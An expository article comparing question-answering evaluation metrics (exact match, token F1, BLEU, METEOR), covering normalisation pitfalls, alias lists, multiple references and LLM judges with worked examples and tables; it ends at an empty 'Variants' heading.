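# Choosing evaluation metrics for question answering: exact match, token F1, BLEU and METEOR compared

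## How an answer is scored against a reference

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. To measure how good a system is, researchers give it a fixed list of questions, the test set, and compare each answer it returns (the candidate answer) with one that a person wrote or marked beforehand (the reference answer, or "gold answer" in many papers). People can do the comparing, and all other methods are judged against human verdicts. But a test set may hold ten thousand questions, and developers want a new score after each change to a system, so they usually use an automatic metric.

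*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) defines an evaluation metric as a function that takes a reference and a candidate and returns a number. For the metrics compared here, that number runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The function receives only the two strings of text, not the question or the passage that contains the answer.

Four scoring functions are common in question answering. Exact match gives 1 if the two strings are the same after light clean-up, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. BLEU and METEOR, which were designed for machine translation, also count shared words. BLEU can also match runs of several words, and METEOR accepts a synonym or the same word with a different ending.

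### Extractive and free-text answers

In extractive question answering, the answer is a span of words copied from a given text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, from Wikipedia articles. One of its questions is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the reference answer is "gravity", which comes from a paragraph explaining that water vapour condenses and "falls under gravity". Crowdworkers marked the answers by highlighting them in the paragraph, so every correct answer appears there word for word. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, one benefit of this format is that span answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones.

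In free-text question answering, the system words the answer itself. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) presents NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films. One question about *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?" The relevant line of the plot summary says that Dana Barrett "has had a son, Oscar". The reference answer is "her son", a phrase that does not occur in that line. Kočiský and colleagues told their annotators to use their own words and disabled copying from the summary.

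The two formats overlap. NarrativeQA answers are free-form, but they average under five tokens, and 44% of them appear word for word in the summary. Today's language models also write free text even when the task is extractive, so the evaluator has to extract the candidate answer from the output before applying any metric. *BOS Summary* (2026), which scores models on the extractive set QuAC, takes whatever follows the label "Answer:" and deletes any text in which the model has continued into the next turn of the dialogue. A mistake in this step can lower a system's score for a correct answer.

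### Tokens, precision and recall

Overlap metrics count tokens, units of text that are usually words or numbers. Most scoring scripts first normalise both answers to remove unimportant differences. SQuAD's script lowercases the text and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". NarrativeQA's only lowercases the text and drops the final full stop. What counts as a token also depends on the language. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how language models recall facts, splits Chinese and Japanese answers into single characters and warns that the resulting F1 scores are not comparable with those for other languages.

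Rajpurkar and colleagues mention the answers "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". If the first is the reference and the second is the candidate, the reference has four tokens after clean-up (movement, of, monsoon, trough) and the candidate has two, both of which occur in the reference.

Precision is the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference, which here is 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the candidate, which here is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Extra words in the candidate therefore lower precision, and missing words lower recall.

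Precision and recall are each easy to game on their own. A system that copied out a 100-token paragraph containing all four reference tokens, once each, would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.04. The ordinary average of the two is 0.52, which is far too high for a system that has not picked out an answer. The harmonic mean, twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum, is 0.08. It is the usual way to combine them because it stays close to the lower value. For "monsoon trough" it is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

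Counts of single tokens ignore order, so "trough monsoon" would also score 0.67. Matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, takes order into account. The 2-grams in the cleaned-up reference are "movement of", "of monsoon" and "monsoon trough". The candidate "monsoon trough" matches one of these, but "trough monsoon" matches none. Longer n-grams are stricter about order, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they also tie the score more closely to the exact wording of the reference.

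### Where the four metrics came from

In their 2002 paper *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed the metric (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") as a substitute for human judges of machine translation, whose evaluations could take weeks or months while developers were changing their systems daily. They assumed that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by n-gram precision.

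Banerjee and Lavie (2005) introduced METEOR three years after BLEU to address BLEU's weaknesses. They objected that BLEU does not measure recall directly, so a translation that omits part of the content is penalized only for being short. They also wanted a meaningful score for a single sentence. METEOR matches individual words, accepting shared stems and synonyms as well as identical forms, and gives recall much more weight than precision.

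Neither paper was about question answering. Exact match and token F1 became the standard pair for that task with SQuAD in 2016, which has more than 100,000 questions and came with definitions of both metrics. The pair spread quickly. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) used it in *NewsQA* for extractive questions on CNN news articles, but they doubted that such simple scores were enough for harder material, so they also reported BLEU for their human test-takers.

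Translation metrics became central for free-text answers. Kočiský and colleagues reasoned that generated answers need metrics made for generated text, so for NarrativeQA they chose BLEU-1 (BLEU on single tokens), BLEU-4 (BLEU on n-grams of one to four tokens), METEOR and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is an overlap metric from text summarisation, based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. These four are still NarrativeQA's official metrics. Some researchers report exact match and F1 as well. For example, *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books* (2020) gives them for NarrativeQA alongside BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L.

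BERTScore also came out of translation research. It uses the language model BERT to represent each token numerically in context, then matches each token to the most similar one in the other text. Different words with similar meanings can therefore count as a near match.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, still lists exact match and token F1 for extractive question answering, and BLEU and METEOR for translation. *BOS Summary* and *On the Tip of the Tongue*, both from autumn 2026, score answers with SQuAD's two metrics much as Rajpurkar and colleagues defined them ten years earlier. These two metrics now appear alongside other measures. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports exact match and F1 as standard practice and adds an LLM judge, a large language model that decides whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference.

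### Several references, many questions

People answer the same question in different words, so most test sets include more than one reference per question. For SQuAD, crowdworkers supplied at least two additional answers to every question in the development and test sets. NarrativeQA has two answers per question. The usual rule is to score the candidate against each reference and keep the highest score. If one annotator marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough", the candidate "monsoon trough" gets an F1 of 1 against the first and 0.67 against the second, so its final score is 1.

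Exact match, token F1 and METEOR compare an answer with each reference and keep the best score. Datasets with unanswerable questions need an extra rule. In QuAC, if at least half of a question's references are "no answer", the system gets credit only for abstaining. Otherwise, the scoring script drops those references and takes the best score over the rest.

Unlike metrics that keep the best score against any single reference, BLEU pools the references, so a candidate can match one phrase from one reference and the next phrase from another. More references therefore mean higher scores. In Papineni and colleagues' tests, the same human translation scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. Best-of scoring has a milder form of the same problem, since an extra reference can raise the maximum but never lower it. Results from test sets with different numbers of references are not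 comparable, whichever metric is used.

A system's exact-match or token F1 score on a test set is the plain average of its scores on the individual questions. For example, three answers with F1 scores of 1, 0.67 and 0 give a system F1 score of 0.56. Their exact-match scores are 1, 0 and 0, which average to 0.33.

BLEU and METEOR instead add up the counts over the test set and compute one score from the totals. Suppose a system gives a one-token answer that matches and a ten-token answer in which two tokens match. The average of the two precisions is (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.6. The pooled precision is 3 matches out of 11 tokens, or 0.27. Pooling lets long answers dominate the score, which is reasonable for translated sentences of similar length but less so for a test set that mixes names with explanations.

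Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU has to agree with human judges only over a whole test set, and that its scores for individual sentences will often be off. For example, "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out when several systems are scored against the same references. Pooling over a test set is therefore reasonable for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether one particular answer is right.

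### False credit and false rejection

An automatic score can be wrong through false credit, a high score for a wrong answer, or false rejection, a low score for a correct one. Some papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. For exact match, a low score is 0. The graded metrics have no official cutoff between high and low scores, so both errors can be larger or smaller.

*Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) includes a question that asks which of two exercise tips would not make a muscle bigger. The reference is "tip B" and the system answered "tip A", which is wrong. Human raters gave the answer 1 out of 5, the lowest mark, but its token F1 was 0.66. Part of that score comes from the shared word "tip", and the rest looks like a side effect of normalisation. If the script deletes "A" as an article, the candidate becomes the single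 token "tip", with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

The opposite case comes from NarrativeQA. The question asks who comes to pick up a package, the references are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and the system answered "two men". According to the summary, two men who are drug dealers arrive at the apartment, so the raters gave the answer 5 out of 5. METEOR and ROUGE-L both gave it 0. Better synonym matching would not have helped, because "two men" and "drug dealers" refer to the same people only in this story, and the metrics don't take the story as input.

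Both errors can occur in a single comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

False credit is worst when the whole answer depends on one small token. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared token F1 with an LLM judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found that F1 had rewarded some answers with wrong dates or names (Laurel for Lauren). One answer gave a composer's birth date as June 3, 1943 instead of 2 June 1943 and still received an F1 of 0.67. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for list answers, ROUGE has the same problem when a system gives 2002 instead of 2000 and the surrounding words match.

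False rejection shows up most clearly when people sit the test. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one person's answer as the candidate and the others as references, and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with the monsoon trough. On NewsQA human exact match was only 46.5%. Trischler and colleagues illustrate why with "1996" and "in 1996", which are equally correct and score 0 on exact match. (They put the F1 at 0.5; by the usual formula it is 0.67.)

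Human answers fall further short of a perfect score when they are free text. Kočiský and colleagues collected two human answers to each NarrativeQA question and scored one against the other. On a scale of 100, the human answers scored 44 on BLEU-1, 20 on BLEU-4, 24 on METEOR and 57 on ROUGE-L. A program that used the reference to find the most similar span in the summary, then copied it, scored higher than the humans on BLEU-1, at 56, although it had the advantage of being scored against two references instead of one.

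Averaging hides the differences between individual scores. A system that answers two thirds of its questions perfectly and scores zero on the rest has the same average F1, 0.67, as a system that gets every date wrong by a day.

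## Exact match

Exact match gives a point only when the candidate is identical to a reference after clean-up. Most of the difficulty is in defining "identical", because the clean-up determines which differences are removed before the comparison.

### The SQuAD script, step by step

Many papers use the clean-up from SQuAD's official evaluation script. The copy that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, makes available does four things to the candidate and to each reference, in this order:

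1. It lowercases every letter.
2. It deletes every punctuation mark and leaves nothing in its place.
3. It replaces the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
4. It collapses runs of spaces into one and trims the ends.

The script then compares the cleaned candidate with each cleaned reference and keeps the highest score. *Experimental Design of Extractive Question-Answering Systems* (Farea and Emmert-Streib, 2024) reproduces a SQuAD question that asks who the Normans' main enemy was in Italy, the Byzantine Empire and Armenia. It has three references: "Seljuk Turks", "the Seljuk Turks", and a nine-word phrase that also lists the Pechenegs and the Bulgars. The candidate "The Seljuk Turks." becomes "seljuk turks" and scores 1, while "Seljuks" scores 0. Skipped questions also score 0 and count toward the average.

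The order of the steps matters. Lowercasing has to come first because step 3 looks only for lowercase articles. The script also has to remove punctuation before articles so that "U.S.A." becomes "usa". In the reverse order, it would treat the final A as an article and return "us".

### What the clean-up destroys

Step 2 deletes decimal points, so an answer of "25 mg" scores 1 against a reference of "2.5 mg" despite the tenfold error. It also turns "-5" into "5", "1/2" into "12" and "2:50" into "250". Step 3 removes the letter A as if it were the article "a", so "hepatitis A" matches a reference of "hepatitis". A reference that is only the letter A, such as a blood group, becomes an empty string, and a system that returns nothing scores 1. Farea and Emmert-Streib found a similar case in practice, in which a faulty reference was the single word "the", the model gave no answer, and the normalised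 comparison counted a match.

In extractive question answering these collisions are probably rare, because the system can answer "25 mg" only if the passage contains it. The risk is higher for a model that writes free text, because it can produce any number. Hugging Face's copy of the script for SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, applies the same clean-up, and so does token F1.

Other scripts avoid some of these errors and introduce new ones. TensorFlow's (2024) script for TriviaQA replaces punctuation with a space instead of deleting it. "2.5 mg" then becomes "2 5 mg", which no longer matches "25 mg" but does match the range "2-5 mg". The clean-up described in VQA's *Results Format Overview*, for a benchmark of questions about images, keeps decimal points, apostrophes and colons, and converts number words to digits. The table applies the three sets of rules to the same answers.

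| Answer | SQuAD | TriviaQA | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 25 mg | 2 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 2-5 mg | 25 mg | 2 5 mg | 2 5 mg |
| hepatitis A | hepatitis | hepatitis | hepatitis |
| 93.5% | 935 | 93 5 | 93.5 |
| X-ray | xray | x ray | x ray |
| U.S.A. | usa | u s | usa |
| zero | zero | zero | 0 |

All three remove the A from "hepatitis A". Anyone scoring answers that contain numbers or single letters can easily check for this by running the clean-up on the reference answers and reading the ones that changed.

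### Correct answers that score 0

Extra words are the most common cause of false rejection. The only words the clean-up removes are articles, so "in 1996" does not match "1996". It also keeps units written in letters, so under the SQuAD rules "25 mg" does not match "25" and "93.5 percent" does not match "93.5". But "93.5%" does match "93.5", since the script deletes the percent sign as punctuation. For the same reason, "20%" matches "20", even if "20" is a count of people. Number words do not match digits either. Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017), in *Quasar*, report that their human testers lost points for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

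Some mismatches are purely typographic. The script deletes only ASCII punctuation, so "1939-45" with a hyphen becomes "193945", while the same dates with a longer dash don't change. It also keeps accents. For a SQuAD question about a unit of force, all the reference answers are "sthène", so a system that answers "sthene" gets 0.

Names are harder, because no clean-up rule can match different names for the same person. If the reference for a question about Apple's chief executive is "Timothy Donald Cook", a system that answers "Tim Cook" scores 0. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) starts from this example and notes that in a 2020 competition, human annotators rated nearly a third of the non-matching answers as definitely or possibly correct. The share can be higher for newer models, which write more freely. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) collected human verdicts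 on 24,258 answers, and in 57% of cases people accepted an answer missing from the reference list.

Some rejections of this kind are correct, however. Li and colleagues take their grading rules from trivia competitions, which accept well-known aliases but require exact dates. Under these rules "Joseph Biden" is correct for "Joe Biden", while "2021" is wrong for "Jan 20, 2021". Exact match gives both answers 0, which is correct only for the date. Even that score is open to dispute, since *On the Tip of the Tongue* counted "1776" as correct when the reference was 4 July 1776.

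### Lists of accepted aliases

The usual way to handle variant names is to list more reference answers. TriviaQA lists about 16 aliases per answer, according to *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017). This method suits the dataset well because most of its answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, for which aliases are easy to collect. In a sample of 200 answers, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) found in *TriviaQA* that 92.85% were such titles and only 4.17% were numerical.

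Si and colleagues measured how much alias lists change scores. They took a BERT-based system that had to find its own passages in Wikipedia and scored its answers with and without aliases. For TriviaQA they used the dataset's own lists, and for the other two datasets they took aliases from Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things.

| Test set | Share of answers with known aliases | Exact match, original references | Exact match, with aliases |
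|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 72% | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| SQuAD | 32% | 18.9 | 19.6 |

Si and colleagues concede that any system would score perfectly if every possible string were listed as a correct answer. So they checked 50 answers per dataset that had changed from wrong to right, and found the change correct for 50 on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD.

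The alias lists did worse when Si and colleagues used them to find extra training passages. About a third of the new SQuAD examples were wrong. In one, the list for "Paris" included "France", although the question asked for a city. In another, the list for "3" included "III", which matched a passage about the APG III system of plant classification. A third question asked for the nickname of Everton football club. The reference answer was "the people's club", and the list included "Everton F.C." Because an alias list depends only on the answer, it fails whenever the question asks for one particular name of a thing.

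The gain also depends on the source of the aliases. On TriviaQA, aliases from Wikipedia raised the score by 4.8 points, while aliases from Freebase raised it by only 2.4. Aliases don't help with ordinary phrases, and 31.8% of the answers in SQuAD are common noun phrases such as "property damage".

### Human scores as a ceiling

Since people word correct answers differently, a perfect system would not reach 100% exact match. Human scores of 77.0% on SQuAD's test set and 46.5% on NewsQA give a rough idea of what is attainable. On SQuAD's development set, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 80.3%, with an F1 of 90.5%. On NewsQA, where Trischler and colleagues had four English speakers answer 1,000 questions, human F1 was 69.4%. A system that scores 45% exact match on NewsQA therefore does about as well as a person, and most of the points it loses are not evidence that it misread the text.

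Most mismatches between human answers on SQuAD come down to how much text people highlight, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Human F1 fits this pattern. It was 95.4% for names of people and 93.9% for dates, but 84.5% for clauses and 82.4% for verb phrases, and it is easier to tell where a name starts and ends than a clause. Clauses make up 18.3% of the answers in NewsQA and 3.7% in SQuAD, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the human scores on the two datasets.

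Systems also score lower on exact match when answers are longer. Farea and Emmert-Streib trained and tested distilBERT, a small language model, on answers of one fixed length at a time. Exact match was 0.84 for one-word answers and 0.47 for five-word answers. The five-word model was trained on far fewer examples, but the decline remained when they kept the training set size constant.

The human score also depends on how one measures it. Trischler and colleagues gave SQuAD development questions to the same four people and got 65.0% exact match, against the 80.3% that Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different test-takers and different reference answers. A human score is therefore a fair comparison only for systems tested against the same references. A model can also exceed that score, because training on tens of thousands of highlighted spans can teach it where annotators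 usually start and stop.

### One name, several metrics

Two papers that report "exact match" may not have computed the same thing. Farea and Emmert-Streib describe three definitions that circulate in software packages for extractive question answering:

- The cleaned texts of the two answers are the same.
- The two answers start and end at the same positions in the passage.
- The score is the average of two accuracies, one for the start position and one for the end position.

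Suppose the reference is "in 2009" and the system answers "2009". If exact match compares positions, the answer scores 0 because the start positions differ. Averaging the start and end matches gives 0.5, which is odd for a metric that is supposed to be all or nothing. If exact match compares text, the score depends on which words are removed first. Farea and Emmert-Streib remove "in" as well as the articles, so the answer scores 1, while the SQuAD script keeps "in" and gives 0.

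On SQuAD's 10,570 development questions, one distilBERT model had an exact match score of 0.609 by text, 0.541 by position and 0.673 by the average. These gaps are about as large as the improvements that papers report for new systems, so a new method can look better only because its developers used a different package.

The meaning of "exact match" has since become less consistent. Some benchmarks keep the term for comparing raw strings and call the comparison after clean-up "quasi-exact match", which would include SQuAD's own metric. In *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (2025), an LLM judge, rather than a string comparison, labels a response "Exact Match" when it agrees with the reference in content and detail, and otherwise "Partial Match" or "No Match". The accepted aliases also vary. TensorFlow's TriviaQA script accepts all of them, but Si and colleagues describe a default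 test set with a single reference per question. A reported score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the script and the list of references.

### Wordy answers from language models

Language models tend to answer in sentences, and "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0 against "Paris". The simplest fix is to ask for short answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the prompt tells the model to give only the exact answer, without explanation, and shows it some examples. Even with this prompt, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B averaged only 37.8% exact match over three English test sets when aliases of the reference answer counted as correct, while an LLM judge accepted about 55% of the same answers. The paper attributes the gap to correct answers with extra words.

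The gap matters more because it varies between models. Google's Gemma-3 12B scored 39.7% on exact match and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B scored 32.3%, but the judge's scores for them were level, at about 52% and 53%. Gemma apparently led on exact match because its answers were closer in form to the references.

Another approach is to let the model write freely and extract the answer afterwards. When *On the Tip of the Tongue* lets models reason first, it tells them to finish with "The answer is" and takes whatever follows. Rules that rely on position are riskier. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025) keeps only the text before the first line break or the final dot or comma, which, taken literally, would cut "2.5 mg" down to "2". *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, takes the last whole number in the final line of the output and compares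 strings only if it finds no number. An output ending in "12 apples in 3 baskets" would therefore be read as 3. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) tries a list of patterns in order of priority, but still warns that the parser will fail on some outputs.

A third option is to loosen the comparison itself. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small models as agents, first applies SQuAD-style clean-up to short answers and looks for an identical string. If there is none, it accepts any answer within an edit distance of 2, meaning that at most two single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one string into the other. This allows for typing errors, but it also accepts "20 mg" for "25 mg", "Laurel" for "Lauren", and any whole number below 100 for any other.

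For arithmetic questions, *EffGen* more sensibly extracts the number and checks whether it is within 0.01 of the reference, so 2.5 and 25 count as different and "1,000" matches "1000". But its search pattern has no minus sign, so it would read -5 as 5.

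## Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares only some of its words with the reference. It is older than SQuAD. Researchers first used it to score answers automatically in 1999, for a system called Qanda, according to *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022).

### The formula

If the candidate has C tokens, the reference has R tokens, and they share S tokens, then precision is S / C and recall is S / R. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

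F1 = 2S / (C + R)

When the predicted and reference answers share no tokens, precision and recall are both 0. Computing their harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so scoring scripts return 0 instead.

Implementations of token F1 differ in how they count repeated words. The SQuAD script that Hugging Face hosts counts a repeated token as shared only as many times as it occurs in both answers. If the reference is "New York" and the system answers "New York, New York", S is 2, C is 4 and R is 2, so F1 is 0.67. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* defines F1 on sets of tokens, which removes repeats, so the same answer would score 1.

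A SQuAD question from Bulian and colleagues' paper shows the whole calculation. It asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference is "location". One system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". After clean-up the candidate has 11 tokens and shares one with the reference, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (11 + 1), or 0.17. (The paper lists 0.14, which is the result if the two articles stay in.)

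If another annotator had highlighted "location of Warsaw within the border region", that reference would have six tokens after clean-up, all of which occur in the candidate. The word "of" occurs twice in the candidate but only once in this reference, so it counts once. F1 is 2 × 6 / (11 + 6), or 0.71. The script keeps the higher of the two scores, so the answer gets 0.71.

### Same words, different order

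If the two cleaned strings are identical, S, C and R are equal and F1 is 1, unless both strings are empty. This happens when the clean-up removes the whole reference, such as blood group "A", and the system returns nothing. Exact match is then 1, but F1 is 0 because there are no shared tokens.

An F1 of 1 does not guarantee an exact match, because the formula ignores word order. This helps with "2 June 1943" and "June 2, 1943", which are the same date but score 0 on exact match, but it also gives "from London to Paris" a perfect score when the reference is "from Paris to London". *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* reports a case in which F1 was 1 even though the reference was 2ℤ, the even integers, and the answer was ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2.

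Apart from the empty-string case, a question's F1 is never lower than its exact match score, so the gap between a system's two averages is the partial credit it received. On SQuAD's test set, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 40.4% exact match and 51.0% F1 for their logistic regression model, and 77.0% and 86.8% for people. Both gaps are about 10 points, but the model missed an exact match on 59.6% of the questions and people on only 23%. Dividing each gap by the share of misses gives an average F1 of 0.18 for the model's non-matching answers and 0.43 for people's, so people's misses were much closer to the reference on average.

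### Sensitivity to length

Extra words lower F1 even when the answer is right. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1, and "The country is Sweden" scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.40. If the scoring script removes articles, the sentence has three tokens and scores 0.50.

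The penalty for extra words depends on the length of the reference. The table shows the F1 of a candidate that contains the whole reference plus extra words.

| Reference length | 1 extra word | 3 extra words | 10 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 2 tokens | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 5 tokens | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Names, years and yes/no answers therefore lose the most when a model puts them in a sentence.

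Token F1 also stays the same if the candidate and the reference trade places. Bulian and colleagues object to this symmetry because adding a relevant detail and leaving one out are not equally bad. One of their SQuAD questions asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the system answered "rain", which is close to the opposite, but F1 is 0.67. Swapping the reference and the answer would also give 0.67.

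Since length has such a large effect, so does the prompt. Chen, Gu and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a test set that consists, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the full conversation every time and changed only the instructions for answering:

| Answering prompt | Average F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
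| Prompt from the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7% |
| Prompt from LoCoMo's own paper | 36.1% |
| Prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9% |

They attribute the 34-point difference entirely to verbosity. That may be slightly too strong, since they report only F1 for the three prompts, and a new prompt can also change what a model answers. But such a large difference is hard to explain otherwise. For comparison, the best and worst of the ten methods they ran on LoCoMo with another model were 21.5 points apart when an LLM judge scored the answers. A paper could beat all its rivals on F1 by asking for shorter answers.

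The ranking can stay the same if all systems answer in much the same style. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a study of questions about long documents, scored the same outputs with token F1 and with GPT-5 as a judge. The judge's scores were consistently higher, but the experimental conditions came out in the same order. On answerable questions, the gap between giving models the whole document and giving them only retrieved passages was larger under the judge, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tend to add an explanation to a yes or no, which lowers their F1.

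One common remedy is to use the same terse prompt for every system. Another, which *Memory in the LLM Era* uses, is to have a language model shorten the answers before scoring. Shortening also works for answers that already exist, but the model may drop or change something, so it is worth reading a sample of the shortened answers. Switching to an LLM judge removes most of the length problem, but the results still depend on prompts. Chen, Gu and colleagues warn that a lenient judge prompt can reverse the ranking of methods.

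### False credit

When a candidate and a reference both have n tokens and differ in exactly one, F1 is (n − 1) / n. One wrong token therefore lowers F1 from 1 to 0 in a one-word answer, to 0.67 in a three-token date, and to 0.9 in a ten-word answer. For a given length, the drop is the same even if the wrong token is the only one that matters.

For example, a SQuAD question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and a system answered "P is not equal to NP". This answer is about a different pair of classes, but five of the six tokens in each string match, so F1 is 0.83.

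ROPES, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions, is prone to this problem because its questions generally offer two options that share a word, such as "tip A" and "tip B". In a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, the answer "tip A" scored 0.66 against "tip B" because the clean-up removed the "A". If the "A" had been kept, one of two tokens would have matched and the score would have been 0.50. With the "A" removed, a system that always chose the wrong tip would average 0.67 on such questions. Wrong answers were also common. The researchers rated 500 ROPES answers that had failed exact match and gave about 400 of them the lowest mark.

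The comparison of F1 with an LLM judge in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* covers a wider range of errors. Its 1,176 questions come from ten test sets for agents that search the web. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and a manual check of 100 of its verdicts found strong agreement. These are some of the cases in which F1 and the judge disagreed:

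| Reference | Candidate | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 | wrong |
| 1 + 3x + 6x² + 8x³ + … | 1 + x + x² + x³ + … | 0.82 | wrong |
| 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | correct |
| 2 (which stanza?) | Second | 0 | correct |
| eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | 0 | correct |
| one person (who decides in an autocracy?) | Autocrat | 0 | correct |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | correct |

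F1 doesn't cause all of these errors. The SQuAD script deletes commas, so it would score "56,000" against "56000" as 1; the zero comes from a different clean-up. "eddieredmayne" is a faulty reference. The other errors would remain with any clean-up, because a wrong digit in a date changes only one token of three, and "Autocrat" shares no token with "one person". The paper lists examples without counting them, so it doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs.

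False credit does more damage when F1 is also the training signal. Several research groups have trained search agents by reinforcement learning with F1 as the reward, so a date one day off gets two thirds of the reward for a correct one. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* replaced this reward with the verdicts of a small LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The resulting agent did substantially better on the test questions. A larger Gemini model graded the test, which could have favoured the new reward. However, training with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano as the judge worked about equally well, so using related models for training and grading probably explains little of the gain.

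### Why F1 is not a graded scale

Bulian and colleagues used human ratings to test whether token F1 measures an answer's degree of correctness. They took answers to SQuAD questions that had failed exact match and showed raters the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate. Raters accepted a candidate if it conveyed at least the same information as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. The researchers collected 23,260 ratings. Raters accepted 55% of the reference-candidate pairs, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

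Most of the completely wrong answers had an F1 of 0. Above 0, the score gave little information about correctness, because the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers was similar at different levels of F1. Elsewhere, the paper says that raters accepted almost all answers above 0, which is hard to reconcile with a sizeable number of rejections. F1 is probably uninformative above 0 because systems on SQuAD copy their answers from the passage. An answer that overlaps with the reference usually comes from the same place in the text, so F1 mostly measures how closely the start and end of the copied text match the reference.

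Individual cases show why no cutoff would work well. When the question asks which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" scores 0.8 against "secondary school teachers", and the two are equivalent because the question already mentions teachers. "O notation" and "Big O notation" also score 0.8, but the raters did not consider them equivalent. They also rejected "June" against "every June", which scores 0.67. Yet they accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which scores 0.29 but is more complete than the reference, "HIV/AIDS".

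Token F1 gives some correct answers a score of 0, and a reader may need the question or the passage to see that they are correct. When the question is who Tesla thought would run the world, "Queen Bees" gets 0 against the reference "women", although the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor for women. "0.5–1.4 m" gets 0 against "50–140 cm", the same range in another unit. "Napoleon" gets 0 against "Napoleon's" because deleting the apostrophe turns the reference into the single token "napoleons".

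### More references, higher scores

Bulian and colleagues measured how much extra references raise F1 on SQuAD's development set, which has an average of three references per question and a maximum of six. They scored three systems against one reference and against all the references, and compared the scores with the share of answers that human raters accepted.

| System | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Accepted by raters |
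|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

F1 was 9 to 10 points below the human figure with one reference and about 2 points below with all of them. The gain of roughly 7.5 points was almost the same for all three systems, so their ranking did not change. But a difference of that size between two papers' scores could come entirely from the number of references they used.

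The last two columns agree closely even though F1 scores some individual answers wrongly. It gives partial credit to wrong answers and withholds credit from right ones, but these errors partly cancel in the average. They may cancel less on a dataset with more dates or wordier answers.

### Variants

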